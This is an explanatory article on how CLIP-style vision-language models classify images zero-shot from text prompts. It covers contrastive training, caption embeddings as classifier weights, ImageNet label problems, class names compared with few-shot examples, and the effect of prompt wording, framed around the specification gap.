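# Zero-shot classification from natural-language prompts in CLIP-style vision-language models

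## What the specification gap is and how CLIP turns a sentence into a classifier

Sorting photographs of dogs from photographs of cats is a standard exercise in computer vision. The task can be described in a few words, and anyone familiar with both animals can do it, but writing a rule for it is much harder. Dogs and cats both have fur, a tail and four legs, and they overlap in size and colour. The computer receives a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel, and no one has found a usable hand-written formula that goes from those numbers to "dog".

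The usual way round the problem is to collect a few thousand photographs, pay people to label each one "dog" or "cat", and let a learning algorithm adjust a model until its answers agree with the labels. That works well, but it conveys the request only indirectly, through examples, and the model can learn any pattern that separates the two groups. If most of the dogs stood on grass and most of the cats lay on sofas, a model that distinguished grass from sofas would do nearly as well in training as one that distinguished dogs from cats. Labelling is also expensive. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, took more than 25,000 workers to annotate 14 million images in 22,000 categories, according to OpenAI's 2021 web page introducing CLIP, a different approach.

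That approach is to type the names of the categories. CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) scores how well a picture matches a sentence, so a user can supply "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and assign each picture to the category whose sentence scores higher. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples from the task. "CLIP-style model" refers to CLIP and its many successors. How far typing the words restores the directness of asking a person depends on how the sentence affects the decision.

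### Specification and the gap

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) use "specification" to mean conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers want. They distinguish three levels, using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants, including that the robot delivers the mug promptly and breaks nothing on the way. The design specification is what the designer builds in, such as a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does.

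The designer of an image classifier wants a model that classifies any image correctly, but can only specify one that makes the fewest mistakes on a given set of labelled pictures. Rudner and Toner call this specification a proxy, and they credit part of the progress in image classification to how easy it was to find a good-enough one.

A specification gap is the difference between the category or goal a person means and the decision rule the system applies. In the briefing's terms, it is the gap between the ideal specification and the revealed one. It differs from an error rate, because a model can misjudge a blurred photograph while applying roughly the right rule, and the lawn-and-sofa model can score perfectly on a test in which every dog is outdoors. Rudner and Toner worry most about gaps that stay hidden in testing. They cite a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants, based on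 the résumés of people it had already hired. After several months, the engineers found that it marked down phrases like "women's chess club captain". The engineers had wanted strong candidates, but the rule the tool learned favoured candidates who resembled earlier ones.

CLIP's design specification has two parts. OpenAI fixed the training data and objective in 2021, and the user later adds a few sentences. The user can change nothing else, so the effect of those sentences depends on what CLIP was trained to do.

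### Training on captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper behind CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the public internet. For wide coverage, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. They built the query list starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. People had written these captions for visitors to the page, not to label the images.

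Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict captions word by word, but it learned slowly. A simpler model, which predicted only which words a caption contained and not their order, learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times as fast. Training the model to match captions to pictures instead made learning another four times as fast. Radford and colleagues attribute this to the variety of text people write next to pictures, which makes the exact wording hard to predict, while deciding which caption as a whole belongs to which picture is probably easier.

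CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each is a neural network that turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers (vector) that represents the image or text. For the image encoder, the researchers tried both ResNets, an established type of network, and vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and process them much as a language model processes words. The text encoder is a transformer that takes in at most 76 word fragments. Its basic size has 12 layers and 63 million parameters. A final linear step gives image and text vectors the same number of entries, and the system then rescales each vector to length 1. Multiplying an image vector and a text vector entry by entry and adding up the results then gives their cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite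 directions.

Each training step takes a batch of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs and computes the cosine of every image with every caption. That makes about a billion cosines, of which 32,768 belong to true pairs. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $v_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$, and $\alpha$ for a positive number that scales the cosines up. The loss for the images, which training tries to make small, is

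$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\alpha\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\alpha\,u_i\cdot v_j}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true caption of image $i$ out of all 32,768 captions in the batch. A second loss, $L_{\text{text}}$, does the same for each caption, using the probability of its true image out of all the images in the batch. CLIP's loss is called symmetric because it averages the two. Lowering it draws true pairs together and pushes false pairs apart, and "contrastive" refers to the pushing apart. A batch of that size will contain many dogs, and for a photo of one dog, the loss treats the caption of another dog's photo as just as wrong as a caption about a tractor.

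The scale $\alpha$ determines how strongly a small difference in cosine affects the predicted class probabilities. Researchers usually write it as one divided by a "temperature". Radford and colleagues learned it during training, along with the model's other parameters. They started it at about 14, equivalent to a temperature of 0.07, and capped it at 100 because training became unstable without a cap.

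Training rewards CLIP for estimating which text accompanies which picture on the web, without reference to categories. The model learns the concept of a dog only to the extent that people write "dog" next to pictures of dogs. People do this often, which is why the method works as well as it does. But when a user types category names, CLIP picks the one most likely to accompany the picture in a caption, which may not be the one that describes what the picture shows.

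### The sentence as a set of weights

To classify a picture, the user draws up a candidate list, the set of captions from which the classifier has to choose. Most people put the class names into a prompt template such as "a photo of a {label}", whose wording affects the result. The text encoder embeds every caption on the list and the image encoder embeds the picture. The cosines, multiplied by $\alpha$, then go through a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If $u$ is the embedding of picture $x$ and $w_c$ the embedding of the caption for class $c$, the probability of that class is

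$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{\alpha\,u\cdot w_c}}{\sum_{k}e^{\alpha\,u\cdot w_k}}$$

Suppose a photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.22 with "a photo of a cat". Those are close. At a scale of 100 they become 27 and 22, and since only the difference matters to the softmax, the result is

$$p(\text{dog}\mid x)=\frac{e^{27}}{e^{27}+e^{22}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5}}\approx 0.993$$

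or 99.3% for dog. With no scaling at all, the same two cosines would give 51.2%. At the starting value of about 14 they would give 67%. So most of the apparent certainty comes from the scale, and training arrived at that scale for a much bigger contest. Had the true caption led 32,767 rivals by the same 0.05, its probability would have come out at less than half a percent; to reach 99% against that many rivals it would have needed a lead of about 0.15. Carried over to a list of two, the same multiplier turns a slight preference into near certainty. It would be a mistake to read the 99.3% as the share of such photographs that really show dogs. A picture with cosines of 0.17 and 0.12 gets the same 99.3%, although it matches both captions less well.

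The formula is also that of a very old kind of machine, the linear classifier. A linear classifier holds one list of weights per class. It multiplies each entry of the picture's vector by the corresponding weight, adds up the products, and picks the class with the largest sum. Normally the weights come from fitting the classifier to labelled examples. Here they are simply the entries of the caption's embedding. With two captions the rule comes down to answering "dog" whenever

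$$u\cdot(w_{\text{dog}}-w_{\text{cat}})>0$$

which describes a flat boundary through the space of image vectors, and the two sentences fix its tilt. Radford and colleagues accordingly describe the text encoder as a hypernetwork, meaning a network whose output serves as the weights of another one. In the same spirit they treat every training batch as a small made-up classification task with 32,768 classes and one example of each. The practical benefit is that the text encoder runs only once per candidate list. The user stores the resulting weights and applies them to any number of pictures.

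This makes the revealed specification unusually easy to obtain. The rule a CLIP-style model uses to choose "dog" over "cat" is a single list of a few hundred numbers, which anyone with the model can print. The list is hard to interpret because no single number stands for ears or snouts, and users have to run images through the model to find out whether the boundary lies where they wanted it.

Experiments on the size of the text encoder provide evidence that it affects zero-shot classification through the classifier weights it produces. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) combined each of five image encoders with each of six text encoders and trained every combination on two caption collections, of about 3 million and 12 million pairs. For most image encoders, average performance on 30 zero-shot tasks rose as the text encoder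 grew, then peaked and fell. The performance of linear probes did not fall. A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted with labelled examples on the model's frozen image embeddings, so it bypasses the text encoder. The image embeddings were therefore still good, but the weights made from captions had got worse. Char and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in oversized text encoders, and they fixed it by applying a stronger penalty on large parameters only in the text encoder.

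With far more data, the effect reverses but is still limited to zero-shot accuracy. In *Xray-Visual Models*, a Meta project that uses billions of Facebook and Instagram posts, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) enlarged the text encoder in three steps. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 71.2% to 72.1%, while linear-probe accuracy stayed at 83.1%.

### ImageNet and its variants

Most headline figures for zero-shot classification refer to ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories. It has 1.28 million training photographs, which zero-shot models do not use, and a validation set of 50,000 on which researchers compare models. Several other test sets reuse some or all of its categories with different pictures:

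- ImageNet V2 consists of new photographs that researchers collected by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white drawings of the same 1,000 categories.
- ImageNet-R, for "renditions", has paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures and other depictions of 200 of the categories.
- ImageNet-A, for "adversarial", has unaltered photographs that its makers selected because a ResNet-50, a standard older model, got them wrong.
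- ObjectNet has household objects photographed from odd angles and in odd places; 113 of its 313 categories overlap with ImageNet's.

Their use is in measuring effective robustness, the accuracy on such pictures above what the ordinary ImageNet score would predict.

### The model family

Google's ALIGN came out in the same year as CLIP and uses the same idea. OpenAI released CLIP's weights but not its training data, which prompted OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation. Many OpenCLIP models were trained on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web. According to *CLIP Tricks You* (2026), Meta's MetaCLIP kept CLIP's method but used a larger, higher-quality dataset. Google's SigLIP, from 2023, changed the loss. CLIP's loss compares each image with all the captions in the batch, while SigLIP's uses a sigmoid function to score each image-caption pair separately as a match or non-match.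 Zero-shot classification works the same way in SigLIP, choosing the class whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to the image.

Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, list the scores of several of these models with an image encoder of the same modest size (ViT-B/16, about 86 million parameters) and the same input of 224 by 224 pixels:

| Model | Main difference from CLIP | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
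|---|---|---|
| CLIP | | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP | public LAION data | 70.2% |
| MetaCLIP | larger and better-selected data | 72.4% |
| SigLIP | sigmoid loss, Google's own data | 76.2% |
| DFN | a separate network filters the training pairs | 76.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | adds captioning and image-only training tasks | 78.2% |

That is a gain of ten points without a larger image encoder. Part of the gain needs qualifying, however. Tschannen and colleagues point out that DFN's filtering network had learned from ImageNet, and they used a larger model to help select the final training examples for their own small model. Accuracy also varies within the family. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports training a small OpenCLIP image encoder on LAION-400M with SigLIP's loss and reaching 57.5%, whereas the SigLIP 2 model with the same patch size reaches 74.0% on slightly larger images.

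OpenAI's original CLIP is still used in 2026, mostly as a component of other systems. Char and colleagues list image generators, video models and segmentation tools that build on it, as well as generative vision-language models, which write answers to questions about images. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests CLIP's encoder in these generative models, alongside SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2.

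### Headline accuracy and how to read it

The first zero-shot result of this general kind on ImageNet was 11.5%, from Visual N-Grams, which Ang Li and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory published in 2017. CLIP reached 76.2% in 2021, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all 1.28 million labelled photographs. Much of the improvement came from scale and newer architectures. CLIP used ten times the data and, Radford and colleagues estimate, probably more than 1,000 times the training compute. When they trained a small CLIP model on the same Flickr photographs as Visual N-Grams, it matched the older system's accuracy within a day on a single GPU.

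The highest figure since then appears to be 88.3%, from February 2023. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), from Google, reports it for BASIC, a proprietary contrastive model trained with Lion, an optimisation method that the researchers found by automated search. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) suspect that the private image collection used to train Google's models of that generation is tuned for ImageNet, which would make the results somewhat less than "zero-shot".

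Among models that anyone can download, Meta's Perception Encoder has the highest zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Bolya and colleagues reported 85.4% in April 2025, two months after SigLIP 2 reached 85.0%. Perception Encoder was trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs and then on 22 million captioned videos. Xray-Visual, the newest of the large successors, was trained on about 15 billion pairs and reaches 83.3%. The 89.3% that Mishra and colleagues give in their introduction is not a zero-shot result, because it comes from a linear probe fitted to ImageNet's training labels.

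The record has therefore not changed since early 2023, partly because of problems with ImageNet. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that around 20% of ImageNet's labels are flawed. For the class "polecat", only 32% of the images are labeled correctly. The researchers tested five models in the same setup. On the full validation set, SigLIP 2 came first with 85.0%, followed by an OpenCLIP model with 84.4%. On the 73% of images whose labels passed several rounds of human checking, OpenCLIP led with 93.2% to SigLIP 2's 92.9%. Those images are probably easier than the rest, so the higher scores mean little by themselves. But the change in order suggests that a half-point difference on ImageNet is too small to show which model is better.

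In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel every validation image in 625 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. About 38% of these images showed objects from more than one class. For example, one image that ImageNet labels "sunglasses" also shows a T-shirt and a bubble. Another 4% of the images showed nothing from ImageNet's list of classes. On the new labels, the accuracy of the largest SigLIP 2 model rose from 84.1% to 87.1%, and that of GPT-4o, a generative vision-language model from OpenAI, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at 90%. The new scoring accepts any of an image's valid labels and counts every answer as correct where no valid label exists, so part of the rise was bound to happen.

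A narrower comparison avoids that problem by using only the 1,894 images for which the annotators settled on a single label that contradicts ImageNet's. Every model does badly on these images, but the three supervised classifiers, including EVA-02, match the new label only 27% to 29% of the time, compared with 34% to 36% for the SigLIP models. This suggests that the supervised classifiers learned the ImageNet labellers' habits, including their mistakes, along with the categories. This interpretation calls for some caution because the annotators could see several models' predictions while they worked.

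## Stating a category in words compared with showing labelled examples

A classifier that learns from labelled pictures also picks up the habits of the people who labelled them, as the mislabelled ImageNet photographs suggest. A user who types "a photo of a dog" hands over no pictures, and so none of those habits. The argument that words close the specification gap has four premises, and each of them can fail on its own:

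1. The words pick out the category the person means. This fails if someone fluent in the language could read the candidate list and still sort the pictures differently from how the person intended. ImageNet's class "canoe" invites that kind of trouble. Volkov and colleagues note that its training pictures show various boats, canoes among them, while its validation pictures show only kayaks.
2. The text encoder turns the words into a vector for that category. A different vector that sorted the same image embeddings much better would be evidence against this.
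3. Pictures of the category score higher with its caption than with any other caption on the list. No caption can achieve this if the image encoder has discarded the details that set the category apart. In that case a classifier will stay poor however many labelled pictures go into fitting it.
4. All this still holds on unfamiliar pictures. A large fall in accuracy on drawings, or on photographs from a new source, would count against it.

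If all four are true, the system's rule matches the category the person had in mind. A high benchmark score shows only that the caption vectors and image embeddings work well together on the benchmark's own pictures. It doesn't show that the benchmark's labels match what a particular user means, or that the rule would still work on different pictures.

### Why a name may do better than examples

Suppose every smiling face in a training set has a red bar under it and every frowning face has a blue bar. A classifier that uses expression and one that uses colour both fit the labels perfectly, and more pictures of the same kind will not distinguish between them. Colour is probably easier to learn, and a model that learned it would classify a smiling face above a blue bar as a frown.

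*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduces HappyFaces, a set of pictures with the same ambiguity. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" written on them and the other faces have "SAD". The unlabelled pictures contain all four combinations of expression and word. The paper proposes an algorithm that finds both rules the labels allow, then asks a person how to classify a picture on which the two rules give different results. A user who types "a smiling face" has, in effect, already answered that question, since the phrase refers to the expression and not the bar or the lettering.

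Radford and colleagues make the same case for ordinary photographs. A photograph usually contains many things, and one labelled example does not show which of them the label refers to. A learner can assume that it refers to the main object, but this is not guaranteed. They argue that language lets the user specify the concept directly, so that it is "communicated" and the model does not have to infer it.

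### What a class name was worth in 2021

Radford and colleagues measured this advantage by fitting linear probes to CLIP's image embeddings with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled pictures per class, and comparing them with zero-shot CLIP, the classifier made from class names. Training a classifier on so few examples is called few-shot classification, and a probe fitted with four pictures per class is a 4-shot probe. Averaged over 20 datasets, zero-shot CLIP matched the 4-shot probe. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it matched the 16-shot probe, which used 16,000 labelled photographs.

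The number of labelled pictures per class needed to match the names varied widely between datasets. The researchers estimated it for each dataset by interpolating between the numbers of pictures they had tried. The estimates ranged from less than one to 184, with a median of 5.4. The mean was much higher, at 20.8, because a fifth of the datasets needed a lot of examples. One labelled picture per class beat the names on Flowers102, a collection of flower species, and EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images.

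These figures somewhat overstate how well CLIP classifies from words alone. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked CLIP's accuracy on full validation sets while developing it. Those sets often have thousands of labelled examples, which someone with a new task would not have.

In a comparison with CLIP, five people each looked at 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs and chose one of 37 breeds, or "I don't know", for each. They had no example pictures and could not search the internet. Their average accuracy was 53.7%, compared with 93.5% for CLIP. When they did name a breed, they were right 69.7% of the time.

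The difference between CLIP and people mostly reflects who had already learned the breeds, so it is weak evidence that words work better on CLIP. A person who has never come across a breed learns little from its name, whereas CLIP had trained on captions from the web, where pets are common. The result does show that a bare name can be enough when the training captions have covered a category well.

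### Whether the fault lies in the words or in the image features

A linear probe fitted to all of a dataset's labelled pictures gives a yardstick for the words, because it differs from zero-shot CLIP mainly in where its weights come from. With enough labelled pictures, the probe's weights should be close to the best available, so its accuracy is roughly a ceiling on what any caption could achieve. Write $A_{\text{words}}$ for the share of pictures that the zero-shot classifier gets right and $A_{\text{probe}}$ for the probe's share. The zero-shot error then splits into two parts:

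$$1-A_{\text{words}}=(1-A_{\text{probe}})+(A_{\text{probe}}-A_{\text{words}})$$

The probe's error rate, $1-A_{\text{probe}}$, measures the mistakes that remain even with near-ideal weights, which suggest a problem with the image features or wrong labels. Better weights would remove the remaining mistakes, measured by $A_{\text{probe}}-A_{\text{words}}$, which suggest a problem with the words or the text encoder. On ImageNet, the probe reached 85.4% accuracy and the class names 76.2%, so 14.6 of the 23.8 points of error would remain with the probe's weights, and the other 9.2 come from the weights that the words produced.

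On most of the 27 datasets, Radford and colleagues found that the classifier built from prompts scored 10 to 25 percentage points below the probe trained on labelled examples. The gap was within three points on only five datasets, where both classifiers exceeded 90% accuracy. The prompts do not account for the whole gap, because a probe can also gain accuracy by fitting the peculiarities of one dataset. The ImageNet probe's 9.2-point advantage, for example, did not carry over to other kinds of pictures of the same objects. The gap is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the accuracy lost in turning prompts into classifier weights.

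Zero-shot CLIP was weak at classifying satellite images and German traffic signs, counting objects in computer-generated scenes, judging the distance to the nearest car, and detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue. The probe results show that these failures have different causes. On traffic signs, a probe on CLIP's embeddings beat a probe on the best ImageNet-trained model by 14.7 points, so the embeddings evidently contain a lot of information about signs that classification from the class names did not use. On counting and tumours, accuracy was low even with a probe, so rewording the captions could not have helped much.

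It is harder to tell whether the words failed to pick out the category or the text encoder turned good words into a bad vector. One check is whether people can do the task. Radford and colleagues point out that non-experts can count objects and recognise traffic signs, which suggests that these categories are easy enough to convey in words and that the text encoder is the weak point for signs. But the traffic-sign dataset and Flowers102 were apparently both released without English class names, so someone had to write names before CLIP could be tried on them.

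Other categories have no good short description. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that many complex tasks and visual concepts are hard to specify through text alone. *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (2025) reports a mean accuracy of 35.69% for zero-shot CLIP models on specialised types of document page, and attributes many errors to ambiguous prompts and to the page types themselves. Without a probe trained on the same embeddings, it is hard to tell how many of these errors better wording would have prevented.

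### The pointers problem

The traffic signs are a small example of what John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, calls the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, he argues that what people value depends on things they infer about the world and do not observe directly. An AI system may contain a variable that corresponds to one of these things, but people still need a way to indicate that variable. The system may also contain no such variable, and CLIP's poor results on counting look more like this case.

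In Wentworth's own example of the pointers problem, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but the person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world about as high as one without the genocide. So the pointers problem is not in itself a reason to prefer examples to words, since either can fail to single out what the person cares about.

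In *DEFTS*, a paper on few-shot classification, Zeng (2026) tests where CLIP's pointing goes wrong. A zero-shot classifier uses only part of each image embedding. Let $P$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the caption vectors, meaning all the vectors that can be made by scaling and adding them. For an image embedding $u$ and any caption $w_c$ on the list,

$$u\cdot w_c=(Pu)\cdot w_c$$

and whatever lies outside that space has no effect on the scores. With two captions, "dog" and "cat", the space is just a plane. The captions could therefore fail because the space they span leaves out the details that distinguish the classes, or because they sit in the wrong places within it.

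Zeng projected the image embeddings onto the space spanned by the caption embeddings, averaged the labelled pictures of each class there, and assigned new pictures to the nearest average. This was considerably more accurate than using the captions themselves, so the space separated the classes well but the captions were badly placed in it. The test is less informative for ImageNet, whose 1,000 captions span the entire embedding space. A known cause of the bad placement is the "modality gap", in which image and text embeddings occupy different regions, so the pictures of a class do not cluster around its caption. Contrastive training only has to make the right caption score higher than the wrong ones, which it can do without placing the caption at the centre of its pictures.

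### Combining words with a few examples

When participants in the pets experiment saw one photograph of each breed, their accuracy rose from 53.7% to 75.7%, and almost all of the gain came on pictures they had been unsure about. CLIP, by contrast, got worse when Radford and colleagues replaced the class names with one or two pictures per class. Zeng found the same on 12 datasets. CLIP scored 74.7% with class names, while a linear probe scored 55.3% with one picture per class, 65.7% with two and 75.8% with four.

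The difference is that the participants kept what they already knew, while the probe was trained from scratch without the category names. Radford and colleagues tried to retain the information in the names by penalising the probe for moving away from the caption weights. When they tuned the penalty, the best setting was often so strong that the probe reproduced the zero-shot classifier.

Later methods combine the two successfully. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, treat a class name as if it were some number of extra labelled pictures. In their model, the embeddings of a class's pictures scatter around a true centre with variance $\sigma^2$, and the name's embedding misses that centre with variance $\tau^2$. Given $n$ labelled pictures with average $\bar{x}$ and a name with embedding $t$, the best estimate of the centre is

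$$\hat{m}=\frac{n\,\bar{x}+\kappa\,t}{n+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

so a name is worth exactly $\kappa$ pictures. If $\kappa$ is 4, the name makes up 80% of the estimate with one labelled picture, half of it with four and 20% with sixteen.

The best value of $\kappa$ in their tests was 4 for CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, 8 for MetaCLIP and Perception Encoder, and 1 for a model whose makers had aligned text to an already trained image encoder with only 12 million captions. Names may have improved between CLIP and SigLIP 2 even though $\kappa$ is the same for both. It is a ratio, so it does not change if the pictures of a class cluster more tightly and the names land closer to them in the same proportion.

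Average accuracy on the 11 datasets that Bensaid and colleagues used shows the improvement more directly. DINOv3, in the last row, is an image encoder with no matching text encoder, so its results are based only on labelled pictures.

| Model | Names only | With 1 picture per class | With 16 pictures per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 65.3% | 71.1% | 81.4% |
| Perception Encoder (ViT-B/16) | 79.7% | 82.7% | 88.0% |
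| Perception Encoder (ViT-L/14) | 83.8% | 87.1% | 91.4% |
| DINOv3 (ViT-B/16) | | 62.0% | 86.2% |

Adding one labelled picture per class now improves accuracy if the classifier keeps using the class name, so the drop that CLIP showed in 2021 came from how researchers used the examples. Classification from names alone has become much more accurate, and the gain from adding 16 pictures per class has halved, from 16 points for CLIP to 8 for a Perception Encoder model of about the same size. But even with the strongest encoder in the table, 16 pictures per class remove almost half of the remaining errors.

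The number of labelled pictures needed to match the accuracy of using class names also depends on how the classifier uses the pictures. Volkov and colleagues compared words with nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each new picture the most common label among the labelled pictures closest to it. With SigLIP 2 on ImageNet, words gave an accuracy of 85.1%. Nearest-neighbour classification reached 46.6% with one labelled picture per class and 84.3% with 250, and overtook words only at 500. This is consistent with the smaller numbers from the other experiments, because a linear probe uses a few pictures much more efficiently than nearest-neighbour classification does.

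With the whole training set, nearest neighbours reached 86.6%, only 1.5 points more than the words. But words were 30 to 50 points more accurate than pictures for many classes, and the reverse was true for many others. Words tended to do better where the members of a class look very different from one another, probably because a few photographs cannot cover the variety of a class such as wigs. Volkov and colleagues chose between the two predictions according to how reliable each method had been for the class it predicted, which raised accuracy only to 86.9%. Always knowing which method to trust would have raised it far more.

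All of these comparisons use categories that probably appeared in the training data of CLIP-style models. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) argue that few-shot results are therefore weak evidence of how well a method learns a new category, such as an emerging disease. They made CLIP "unlearn" the classes of seven datasets by shrinking the parameters that mattered most for those classes, then retested 13 few-shot methods. The accuracy of CoOp, which uses the examples to learn the wording around the class name, fell from 71.4% to 15.3%, averaged over datasets and numbers of examples. After unlearning, none of the 13 methods averaged more than 22%.

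The unlearning may have been too harsh to imitate a category that CLIP had never seen. Zero-shot accuracy fell to 0.035%, which is worse than random guessing even among 1,000 classes, so the procedure seems to have pushed the model away from the right answers. But Kravets and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small CLIP models that they trained from scratch without certain classes. This suggests that the labelled examples in ordinary few-shot tests work much as names do, by selecting a category that the model has already learned. Their own method, which adds new parameters outside CLIP's existing layers, reached 32.7% on the unlearned classes with one picture per class and 76.9% with 16.

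## How the choice of class names and prompt templates changes the answer

If a class name works by selecting a category that the model has already learned, accuracy depends on which category it selects. Changing a caption changes the classifier's weights, and even a change that seems trivial to a person can affect accuracy. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that adding "a" before the class name raised CLIP's accuracy by more than five percentage points on Caltech101, a collection of images of everyday objects.

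Wording can go wrong in at least three ways, each of which needs a different remedy. The class name may have several meanings, the caption may differ from the captions in the training data, or the caption may omit something a person would take for granted, such as that every picture comes from a satellite.

### Names with more than one meaning

ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. If the user enters the bare names, the text encoder returns the same vector for both, so the two classes get the same score on every image. A template that adds the same words to both names leaves the scores equal, so the user has to change the names, for instance to "crane bird" and "construction crane".

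"Boxer" is a milder case. Anyone who reads the full list of candidate names in Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, can see that it means a dog. But CLIP's text encoder processes each caption separately, so it can't use the other names as context, and Radford and colleagues point out that "boxer" could just as well refer to an athlete. Adding the same phrase to every caption works here, and they used "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet."

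Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) automated this remedy in *Waffling around for Performance*. They asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, what a dataset's class names had in common and put the answer into the caption, as in "A photo of a breed: a boxer." This raised a small CLIP model's average accuracy over eight datasets from 57.3% to 59.0%, although GPT-3 found a useful common term for only five of the datasets. The largest gain, from 40.8% to 48.9%, was on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images whose class names include "Industrial" and "Residential". The added term there was "land use".

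When Roth and colleagues swapped the category terms between datasets, the correct term usually worked best, which suggests that its meaning mattered. For bird species, however, "bird" gave 52.2% accuracy, slightly less than "food" (52.5%) and "land use" (52.6%). All three did slightly better than no term, so some of the benefit evidently comes from adding a word, whatever it means.

Ambiguity remains a problem in larger models. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for pictures that match the wrong class name with high confidence. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an embedding down into a few active components, here out of 30,000. Many of these components correspond to a recognisable concept. For each ImageNet class, they measured how much each component usually contributes to the match between the class's pictures and its name. They then flagged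 pictures of other things for which some component contributed far more than usual, and inspected them by hand.

Researchers found more than 220 failure cases. Some came from names with several meanings, such as "crane". Others came from compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat", probably because part of the phrase can match a picture that the whole phrase does not describe. The rest involved spurious cues or writing in the picture. Larger models did better on all of them. Templates such as "an image of..." helped with written words but did much less for double meanings, as expected, since they add the same words to every class name.

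Dreyer and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the image embeddings of labelled pictures. These classifiers were more vulnerable to spurious cues than the text prompts were, but did much better on the classes with ambiguous names. So the image embeddings distinguish the bird from the machine, and the error comes from the name or the vector made from it. The catalogue doesn't measure how common such failures are, because the researchers selected pictures that the models had already matched wrongly.

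### Bare words and missing context

Captions on the web are usually sentences, and Radford and colleagues found that single-word captions were rare in CLIP's training data. Replacing the bare class name with "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points. The template is the same for every class, so it adds no information that distinguishes them. It probably helps by making the caption resemble those the text encoder was trained on, and by indicating that the text describes what is in the picture.

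Adding context to a prompt can help because it supplies information that the class name lacks. Radford and colleagues got better results by adding "a type of food" for dishes and "a type of aircraft" for aircraft, and by writing "a satellite photo of a {label}" for satellite images. For pictures of text, putting quotation marks around the words to be recognised also helped. Zhou and colleagues found that adding "centered" before "satellite photo" improved results further.

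Class names often need work before any template can help. Most datasets label pictures with numbers and keep the English names in a separate file. Radford and colleagues describe the choice of these names as somewhat haphazard. OpenAI's *Prompts for Image Classification*, which lists the wording used to test CLIP, gives several names for some classes in a dataset of facial expressions.

Templates can also introduce errors, even when they raise average accuracy. In *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared bare class names with full prompts on 11 datasets. The templates raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 64.0%, but 4.9% of all pictures went from right to wrong. About 6.8% must therefore have gone from wrong to right, for a total of nearly 12% that changed in either direction. The template lowered accuracy from 46.4% to 42.4% on EuroSAT, and from 45.8%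 to 44.3% on a dataset of textures.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to a bias in the template. They measured how closely each EuroSAT picture matched "a photo of a" with no class name, and sorted the pictures into groups of 400 by this score. The model classified the higher-scoring groups more accurately (correlation 0.9).

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. If a picture's resemblance to the template raised its score for every class equally, the ranking of the classes would stay the same. Pictures that resemble a typical captioned photo may also be easier to recognise, and averaging over groups of 400 tends to inflate a correlation. The researchers' correction provides more persuasive evidence. After they trained the model so that "empty" prompts, such as "a photo of nothing", matched all pictures equally well, accuracy varied less from one template to another.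 They acknowledge that the precise mechanism is still unclear.

Zeng's projection experiment showed that CLIP's caption embeddings span a useful space but are poorly positioned within it. Zeng also found that template quality seems to make little difference to how well that space separates the classes. A poor template apparently puts the embeddings in worse positions but preserves the distinctions between them.

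### Averaging over many templates

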